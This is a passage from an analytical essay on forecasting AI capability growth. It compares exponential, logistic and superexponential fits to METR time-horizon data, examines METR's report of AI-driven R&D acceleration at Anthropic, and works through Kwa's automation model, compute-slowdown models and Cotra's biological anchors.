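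The theorem proves that a fixed number of technologies, each with a ceiling, will produce a plateau. The dispute is over whether that number is fixed. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes how the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to develop a successor. For AI, Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge how likely another breakthrough is.

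### The implied ceiling and later results

The paper's single S-curve implies a specific ceiling, which later results can test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons on the original suite of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve's inflection point falls between those dates, when the horizon was about 103 minutes. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at inflection, so the ceiling here is about 206 minutes. A curve with that ceiling and an early growth rate of 1% a day gives 134 minutes for GPT-5 and 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with METR's figures of 138 and 173.

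METR has since changed its tasks, so the ceiling needs adjusting to be comparable with later horizons. The January 2026 suite raised the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by 11% and that of GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages gives a range of 3.8 to 5.3 hours. The table also uses that range for the November 2026 suite, because no conversion between the two suites is available.

| AI | Task suite | 50% horizon | Horizon divided by ceiling |
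|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 12 hours | 2.3 to 3.1 |
| Best public models | November 2026 | 27 hours | 5 to 7 |

METR published the first of these results on 19 December 2025, almost seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the latest of the 15 models in the fit is from November. Opus 4.5 alone doesn't refute the curve, because its very wide 95% interval began well under the ceiling and its results were erratic. According to a commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, it succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours but about half of those that take four to sixteen. The regularisation mistake also inflated METR's figures from before March 2026.

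Even the Opus 4.6 result leaves some doubt about whether the curve is wrong, because the lowest of the 16 estimates constructed earlier for that model was 5.2 hours, about the same as the most generous version of the ceiling. The November result is much harder to reconcile with the curve. For the curve to hold, METR's new tasks would have to overstate horizons at least fivefold, a larger error than any alternative analysis of the earlier suite suggested.

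The two-technology version has a higher ceiling. It stays close to METR's original seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026, when that trend is at roughly 5 hours. By then, reasoning has just passed its halfway point and base models have nearly levelled off, so the overall ceiling is around 10 hours. The 27-hour measurement is above this ceiling too, but by less.

The actual path was steeper than both METR's original exponential and the single S-curve. For November 2026, the exponential was too low by a factor of 3.4 and the S-curve by a factor of nearly 8.

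### The weaker claim about a plateau

Ge and colleagues make claims of different strengths. In places they write that growth is not exponential. Their title, originally a question, became the statement *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* when the work became a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. Elsewhere they call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of it are. They argue that data alone can't rule out either possibility.

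This last claim still holds even though their curves failed, because it follows from the logistic formula and applies just as well to the newest data. If the ceiling were 200 hours, AIs with a horizon of 27 hours would be at 13.5% of it, and the matching exponential would be only 16% higher. Nobody could detect that gap in METR's measurements. But the running forecast of a 2,000-hour horizon in autumn 2028 would be wrong, because the horizon would never exceed 200 hours.

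A ceiling well above the threshold would hardly matter. Compared with the exponential, an S-curve reaches the threshold H* later by about

D × log2(1/(1 − H*/K)).

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a ceiling of 4,000 hours delays the work-year horizon by one doubling, or 3.6 months, and a ceiling of 2,200 hours delays it by about a year. A critic therefore needs a reason to expect a ceiling near or below 2,000 hours to overturn the forecast, and the general point that exponential growth can't last forever doesn't provide one.

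### Moss's four trajectories

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* avoids unequal scoring by fitting four growth curves with the same statistical method. Moss estimates each AI's ability on the January 2026 suite, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and each curve relates average ability to release date differently. In his model, task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, so a linear rise in ability over time means exponential growth in the horizon.

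| Ability over time | Growth of the horizon | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | Slightly superexponential | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
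| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Each date is the mean estimate for reaching a 50% chance of success, with the 95% credible interval in brackets. The choice between exponential and quadratic growth moves the one-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by two and a half years, but whether growth levels off matters more than that choice.

Moss compared the four shapes using a score that estimates how well each would predict a result left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points. This is weaker evidence that the shapes predict equally well than it seems, because when one result is left out, the model can still estimate that AI's ability from its other results, almost regardless of the trend. The score mainly measures how well the model fills gaps in the table of AIs and tasks. A test of the trends would have to leave out all the newest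 AIs and predict their abilities from their release dates.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the comparison had left out the data from before the January suite, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that over the whole period the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best, and that the other shapes would fit the early trend poorly. Moss then combined the two suites and fitted all four shapes again. The scores moved even closer together, to within about three points, which did not support Kwa's guess. But adding the earlier AIs also produced a visible kink, which no single smooth curve fits well. Moss prefers to use only the recent data, partly because they begin at about the kink. He did not fit a trend with a break in it, which might describe the full record better than any of the four shapes.

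Moss's power law could bend in either direction, and the fitted curve bent upwards, with no support for growth slower than exponential. Ge and colleagues found a slowdown in many of the same AIs, which suggests that much of it came from their use of minutes rather than logarithms. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, but the probabilities for that date hardly moved from the prior. A singularity date forecast from these data would therefore reflect the forecaster's initial assumptions.

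The November measurement allows a rough check on his trajectories. His dates make sense only if a month means about 730 hours, counting day and night. With a working month of 167 hours, his exponential trend would have been below one hour in December 2025, when the best AIs were near five. Using the 730-hour month and working back from the curves' crossing dates gives about 21 hours for November 2026 on the exponential trajectory and just under 40 on the quadratic. METR measured 27 hours, within a factor of two of both.

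### Evidence that could separate the curves

Forecasters can backtest each curve on later AIs, preferably scoring the errors in logarithms. The test can distinguish the curves only once they differ by more than the measurement error, which may take longer than a decision-maker can wait. An exponential fitted today will be four times too high after about 15 months if the true ceiling is 200 hours, but only after 28 months if the ceiling is 2,000 hours. The later date is half a year after the exponential forecast for when AI will cross the work-year threshold.

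Knowing the mechanism behind the growth can provide an answer sooner. An epidemiologist can predict where an epidemic will level off from the rate of transmission and the number of people still susceptible, without waiting for the curve to bend. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends this approach and lists forecasters who called a plateau too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise, and energy forecasters expected solar installations to level off, but both trends continued. These examples were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often such predictions are right.

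For trends whose mechanism nobody understands, the essay proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, the chance that a trend of age T survives for another s years is T/(T + s). Dating the AI trend from 2019 gives a 22% chance that it changes within two years, and a 21% chance within the 22 months of the running example. Dating it from the start of 2024, when METR's fastest trend line begins, raises the 22-month figure to 39%. These figures include the chance that growth speeds up as well as the chance that it slows.

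Researchers could test Ge and colleagues' explanation more directly, without waiting for the overall trend to slow. If base models have levelled off, new AIs with their reasoning switched off should do little better than those of late 2024.

Predictions are most useful when they name a date and a cause. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains AIs by rewarding success, takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. It reasoned that spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total for long once it is a large share of it. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that METR reported in November 2026, so the slowdown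 had not appeared by then, though the prediction runs to the end of 2027.

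## Testing a claim that progress has sped up

The estimate that time horizons now grow tenfold a year is a claim that progress has sped up. The best-documented claim of this kind is METR's report of 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

The report claims that the rate of progress changed and that AI caused the change. The null hypothesis for the first claim is a single unchanged trend. The null hypothesis for the second is that other inputs, such as more computing power, staff or data, explain the change. Strong evidence of a speed-up is not evidence about its cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's own safety policy separates the two claims in the same way. The policy's threshold for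 "dramatic acceleration" requires both progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and a plausible case that AI is responsible.

### Trend-break tests

The simplest test of the first claim fits a line that may bend once. If y is a capability score at time t, the model is

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T),

where T is the date of the break. The last term is zero before T, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. The null hypothesis is that c is zero, and the speed-up is the ratio (b + c)/b.

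If the analyst chooses the date of the supposed speed-up in advance, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for 5% of trends that never changed. But analysts usually choose the date after looking at the plot, or let a computer try many dates. Random errors make some stretch of almost any record look steeper than the rest, and both methods tend to pick out that stretch. With 17 evenly spaced points, independent errors and a search over the middle 80% of the record, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 20%.

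Epoch AI ran a test like this on its capabilities index, using the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates, and the best fit had a break on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The bent line beat a straight one on two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The published scores imply that the bend removes about 42% of the straight line's squared error. If someone had named 8 April 2024 beforehand, chance would produce an improvement that large about 0.7% of the time. Allowing for the search over dates raises this to roughly 4%, which is still fairly good evidence of a speed-up, but much weaker than 0.7% would be.

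Even 4% may be too low, because the calculation assumes that errors are independent from one model to the next. If shocks are permanent, as in the random walk with drift, an unbroken trend often strays from a straight line and the test gives more false alarms. When Epoch AI resampled its data, the break date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024 and the speed-up from 1.3 to 3.1 times (both 90% intervals). This first analysis also did not include a curve that accelerates gradually. A bent line will fit better than a straight one even if progress has been speeding up smoothly all along.

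Epoch AI's April 2026 report dealt with some of these problems. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record and scored how well they predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, though several accelerating curves did nearly as well. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep and began with a one-off jump. Tying the break to a known technology leaves less room for tuning than choosing any date, but Epoch AI drew the boundary after the speed-up was already visible.

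The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. But its results covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a speed-up.

If the start date of a speed-up was chosen in hindsight, the best way to test the claim is with new data. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in March 2025 that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six data points supported this. Data from later models confirmed the faster pace.

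### The speed-up at Anthropic

For the new report, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with figures on training compute, headcount and algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of progress, measured at the earlier pace, in one year. METR judged overall that progress had sped up by a factor of about two, but its staff would not be surprised if the true figure were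 near 1.3 or 3.

The 95% interval covers the uncertainty within one analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and the lowest is close to no change. The choice of October 2025 as the break date also matters. If an analyst picks a date because the scores bend there, the estimated speed-up will tend to be too high and its interval too narrow.

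A one-time jump can also look like a bend in the trend. Suppose a company gains 14 points a year, and in the first year one exceptional model adds another 6, after which progress continues at the old rate. The company gains 20 points that year, which looks like a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Over two years it gains 34 points instead of 28, a ratio of about 1.2. If there was just one jump, the estimated speed-up should fall as later models come out.

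Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR's includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. thezvi concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. The unreleased models are good evidence against a single jump, although three models from one company can't establish a lasting rate.

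Adding unreleased models also requires a consistent rule for dates. If an analyst dated public models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, a typical delay of two months would make 14 months of steady progress look like 12. That alone would produce a ratio of about 1.2.

### Catching up after a slow period

METR compares Anthropic with its own past, so the ratio could be high because Anthropic was catching up with competitors or because its earlier progress was unusually slow. METR lists slow growth from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check.

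| | 29 February 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 9 June 2026 | Points a year, before and after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Anthropic model | 126.5 | 146.9 | 162.5 | 12.9, then 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Best model from any company | 126.5 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 14.8, then 18.0 | 1.2 |

Anthropic had the best public model at the start, was three points behind by September 2025, and had regained the lead by June 2026. Falling behind lowered its earlier rate of progress, and catching up raised its later one. The scores have a margin of error of about three points, so the ratios are approximate, but METR's analysis points in the same direction. Lorica reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

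In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted one straight line, rising 14 points a year, to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. It did not test for a break in October 2025. Adding a break on October 1 gives a slope of 12.5 points a year before that date and 16.9 after it, a ratio of 1.35. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from just under 1 to about 1.9, so these data are compatible with an unchanged trend and, just barely, with METR's main estimate.

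The case for a speed-up is therefore stronger for Anthropic than for the whole industry. But catching up can't explain the whole speed-up, because a company can copy its competitors' methods only until it draws level, and 80,000 Hours describes the three unreleased models as better than any the public has seen. Competitors may also have strong unreleased models, which the comparison would have to include.

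The gains could also be real but limited to certain kinds of tasks. Anthropic's index consists of tasks with checkable answers, which are the easiest to train on, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

### Attributing the change to AI

To see what could cause a speed-up, write the yearly rise in the index as

k × g + r,

where g is the yearly growth in the logarithm of training compute, k is the number of points each unit of that growth adds, and r is everything else. If g stays the same, growing compute can account for a large part of progress in both periods and for none of the increase between them. METR is confident that training compute did not begin to grow faster, which leaves r.

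But r includes much more than AI assistance, because progress also depends on the number of researchers, the data they buy and the computing power they use for experiments. METR (2026) had already noted in July that attributing progress to AI requires estimates of how much human research and training compute contribute.

Some critics think that spending explains a large part of the result. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee, reports objections from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind that the public evidence is thin and that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Fast growth in spending does not contradict METR, because a steady rise in inputs produces a steady trend. Spending could explain the speed-up only if spending on something other than training compute accelerated around October 2025. That is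 possible, and it is the rival explanation outsiders are least able to check.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. The argument works for a single breakthrough but is weaker for hiring. If the pace of research depends on the number of researchers, the new hires will keep progress faster for as long as they stay, at least until good ideas become harder to find.

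METR's subjective best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase in the rate of progress, not 80% of progress as a whole. If the rate has doubled, other causes account for 20% of the increase and would have raised the rate to 1.2 times its old level on their own. AI then raised it from 1.2 to 2 times the old level, a factor of 1.67. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

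| Total speed-up | AI's factor if its share is 50% | AI's factor if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |

AI's effect could thus range from a slight speed-up to more than a doubling of the pace of progress, and it depends as much on the size of the total speed-up as on AI's share of it.

The trend steepens in late 2025, when METR thinks other causes probably played a large part, so the change is poor evidence that AI was responsible. For AI to explain the faster progress, its contribution would have had to grow during 2026 and replace whatever started the acceleration. A further rise in the rate of progress during 2026, with no matching rise in other inputs, would be clearer evidence of AI's effect.

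Employees report much larger effects, estimating in informal polls in October that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast but did nothing for the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the work as a whole would go only 1.85 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with a doubling, but also with many other figures.

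### The redacted evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the missing material includes how much of the progress came from compute, data and algorithms. Outsiders would need that breakdown to test the 80% figure. They can partly check the claim of a speed-up against public benchmark scores, but they have to rely on METR's judgment about its cause. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements even with the full evidence.

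Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing the causes would hurt the company commercially and help others go faster. This is a reasonable ground for withholding methods, but a weaker one for withholding whether each broad input grew faster after October 2025 than before. Disclosing that would let outsiders test the rival explanations without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

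The report led several forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner, but the running example should not use its speed-up factor of 1.9. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months comes from recent public models, so it already reflects at least part of any speed-up. Dividing it by 1.9 would cut the wait for a work-year horizon from 22 months to 12 and count some of the same progress twice. The forecast depends more on whether the rate will rise again. After a single change in slope, growth is still exponential, with a shorter doubling time. It becomes superexponential if each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds, which we can't tell from one break in a trend.

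## Forecasts under pessimistic assumptions about scaling

To test whether a conclusion depends on optimistic assumptions, a forecaster who doesn't know whether AI progress will compound can assume that it won't, choose unfavourable values for the other inputs too, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

A sceptic can test the claim that AI will reach a work-year time horizon before 2035 by halving the starting level to 13.5 hours, returning to METR's original doubling time of seven months, and dividing the horizon by a further 33 to allow for Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work. Reaching a work-year would then take 12.3 doublings, which puts the date in early 2034. That is before 2035, though well after the forecast of autumn 2028. This calculation still assumes exponential growth, and a ceiling below 2,000 hours would make the claim false whatever the other values were.

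Whether pessimistic assumptions about scaling are conservative, as forecasters often call them, depends on the forecast's purpose. They lead to later dates, which are conservative for someone arguing that AI will soon automate research because they make the case harder to prove. The same dates are incautious for a company or government that needs safeguards in place before that happens, which should worry more about early dates.

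Combining several pessimistic assumptions can produce a forecast that is much less likely than any one of them. If three inputs are independent and the forecaster sets each at its 20th percentile, the chance that all three turn out at least that badly is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The chance of an overall outcome at least as bad as the forecast is higher, because one very bad input can do as much damage as three fairly bad ones. If the inputs follow normal distributions and contribute equally to a sum, that chance is about 7%. With ten such inputs, it is 0.4%. A conclusion that holds even when every input is set pessimistically therefore has strong evidence in its favor, but failing this test is only weak evidence against it. These probabilities are higher if the inputs share a cause, because bad values then occur together more often. A recession, for example, could cut spending on both chips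 and researchers.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's research note for METR, from February 2026, applies this approach to the automation of AI research. He wanted a model that was easier to understand than the AI Futures Model and deliberately conservative. It has two equations:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI algorithms, S′ is its rate of increase, C is computing power, and L is the number of human researchers. Effective compute is C × S. f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

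In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour on each of the rest. The exponent α limits how much this helps. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much labour, but with α at 0.21, the middle of Kwa's ranges, research goes only 2.6 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder the algorithms become to improve as they get better.

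| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Automated fraction f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Diminishing returns to software, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Returns to labour and compute together, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's share of those returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Human labour, L | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
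| Computing power, C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

Kwa describes the values as educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the exercise. He lists three conservative assumptions. The first is that time horizons do not grow superexponentially, and the model instead uses a fixed starting rate of efficiency growth. The second is that AI automates a growing fraction of research but never all of it. The third is that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the others, so the last few human tasks limit overall progress.

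Another choice in Kwa's model, combining labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, brings the date forward. In this function, doubling compute always multiplies research output by the same factor, however few researchers there are. In the AI Futures Model, a shortage of either input limits how much the other can increase output.

Kwa's note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in the summary and mid-2032 later in the text. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times as high as at the start.

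### Checking the date by hand

Rearranging the second equation gives

log(f/(1 − f)) = v × log(C × S/E),

so the log-odds of automation rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Going from 37.5%, the middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, to 99% raises the log-odds by 5.1. With 1/v at 2.85, also in the middle of its range, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(5.1 × 2.85), or about two million. If efficiency keeps growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and covers that distance in 5.7 years, by autumn 2031.

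The 5-fold rate may not be conservative. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval about 2 to 37). The table repeats the calculation with slower growth and with both ends of Kwa's range for 1/v.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 2.85 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
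| 5-fold | End of 2028 | Autumn 2031 | Spring 2034 |
| 3.5-fold | Mid-2029 | Summer 2032 | Autumn 2035 |
| 2-fold | Summer 2030 | Autumn 2034 | Start of 2039 |

Only the combination of the slowest progress and the slowest automation gives a date after 2036. The table leaves out automation's help with research, which would make the dates earlier. It also leaves out diminishing returns and the slowdown in compute after 2029, which would make them later. Kwa's simulations include all of these and give later dates when automation is slow.

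Kwa's sensitivity analysis identifies two parameters that matter, β and 1/v. Raising β to 0.9 delays the median only to 2034. Raising 1/v above 3.6, so that effective compute must grow more than 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%, delays it to 2036 or later. By these figures, slow automation alone is enough to take the date past 2036, although Kwa concludes that this would also require strongly diminishing returns. If his distribution for 1/v peaks in the middle of its range, about one simulation in ten has a value above 3.6. With the range of 2.1 to 4.2 that he attributes to David Rein, the share is one in six.

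### "Any reasonable timelines model"

Kwa thinks, based on this model and other variations on the AI Futures Model, that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. This is a claim about central predictions, so a 10% chance of later dates doesn't contradict it. The exceptions are broad, though. He uses "a wall" to mean roughly that growth in compute and human labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new ways to turn spending into performance. His own model already includes the slowdown in compute and labour, so the claim depends mainly on continued discoveries.

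A commenter on METR's cross-post of the note replaced the Cobb-Douglas function with one that allows bottlenecks, which economists generally consider crucial, and found that this delayed the forecast date by perhaps two years. The same commenter then set β so high that algorithms never improved, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045.

The second result mostly shows which assumptions produce the conclusion, so it supports the pessimistic method less than it appears to. With algorithms frozen, only f's equation and the growth of computing power remain. Using the middle values again, growth in computing power alone raises automation to about 98% by 2045. Kwa made pessimistic assumptions in several parts of the model but left the automation curve at his best guess, and the curve affects the result more than those parts do. He agreed that its shape is very important and asked for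 ideas on how to measure it.

Kwa offered some evidence for a steep curve, based on uplift, the factor by which AI increases the work that staff get done. In his model, an uplift of 1.6 corresponds to 37.5% automation. If automation was at that level at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier, its log-odds rose by at least 0.88 in a year. At that pace, automation reaches 99% in late 2031. But nobody had measured either level. Kwa took the 1.6 from the AI Futures Project's website, and one of its developers replied that the figure should have been 1.8, which moves the date to early 2030. If uplift was 1.6 but automation a year earlier was 30% instead of 20%, the date moves to 2041.

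The developer also found the model implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa answered that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. Other models also give dates in the 2030s or earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one developer's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. But Kwa derived his model from the group's, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if his method were independent.

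Kwa says he would ideally backtest the model on data from before 2026, but that this is probably not feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. His conservative assumptions make a date in the 2030s more credible to anyone who accepts the automation curve, but they are not evidence for the curve itself.

### Slower growth in computing power

Both equations in Kwa's model contain compute, and many sceptics expect its growth to slow as chips, electricity and money run short. The simplest pessimistic assumption is that the logarithmic growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew 2-fold a year instead of 4-fold, its logarithmic growth rate would halve and horizons would take twice as long to double. In the running example, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 to 7.2 months and the wait for a work-year horizon from 22 to 45 months, which would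 move the date from autumn 2028 to summer 2030.

The timing of the slowdown matters as much as its size. If growth falls to half its rate after s months, a wait that would have been T months becomes s + 2 × (T − s) months.

| Start of the slowdown | Wait for 2,000 hours | Wait for 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 months | 47 months |
| Immediately | 45 months | 95 months |
| After one year | 33 months | 83 months |
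| End of 2028 | 22 months | 70 months |

A slowdown at the end of 2028 comes too late to affect the nearer threshold, but it delays the further one, Lifland's 125 work years, by almost two years.

Whitfill and colleagues derive the proportional rule from a model of how AI companies use compute. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is the quality of algorithms and C is the compute used for training. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

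dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here λ measures the returns to experiments, and β, as in Kwa's model, how much harder new ideas are to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate g, and

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The researchers observe that horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant. If it stays constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the horizon.

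They estimate ε at 0.454 and take λ/β for OpenAI to be about 0.95. With these values, doubling training compute alone would lengthen the horizon by 37%, while doubling all research compute and waiting for algorithms to catch up would lengthen it by 85%.

To test whether ε is constant, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family uses the same algorithms throughout, so any difference in horizon should come from compute. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for models that had used their compute inefficiently. The paper doesn't present this evidence as decisive. The evidence covers only two families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattens a little at the top.

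The forecast uses OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If ε falls as compute grows, as the flattening may indicate, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

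The model is also pessimistic in assuming that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. However many AI researchers a company has, they can't speed up progress without more chips. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself ever faster on existing hardware. Adding human labour to the model makes little difference. With labour included, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so the wait in the running example becomes about 41 months. The researchers don't give a version in which AI labour substitutes for experiments.

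The study's projected dates are already outdated. They extend a trend in which horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, the horizon reaches one month only in 2029, after compute growth has begun to slow. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the 50% horizon reaches a working month in the summer of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

Recent progress has also been faster than the theory predicts. With the study's estimates of ε and λ/β, the current tenfold yearly growth in horizons would require research compute to grow almost 14-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold in Kwa's model. METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up at Anthropic, although growth in experimental compute may have. Something other than the quantity of compute, such as new training methods or AI assistance, probably raised the growth rate of horizons. The proportional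 rule is therefore too simple for the recent past, and slower compute growth might reduce the pace of progress by less than half. The reduction might also be larger than that if the new methods work only while companies can keep devoting large amounts of compute to them.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. It also predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which is about where they are now.

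Evidence on when compute growth will slow consists mostly of projections. OpenAI's projection puts the slowdown around 2028, and Kwa assumes 2029. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expected it to begin in about four years, or around 2029. This agreement is reassuring for forecasts that end before then, but companies can quickly revise their spending plans in either direction. Predictions of slower progress have sometimes been short-lived. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI to improve a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expected it to improve decidedly faster.

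### The biological anchors report

An older dispute shows what can happen to a cautious forecast over several years. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on when transformative AI would arrive. In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

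Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using several comparisons with biology known as anchors. One was the computation in a human brain, with different assumptions about how long the tasks in training must be. The most demanding was all the computation performed by animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight, then projected when a company could afford that much training as spending rose, chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* collects her results:

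| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

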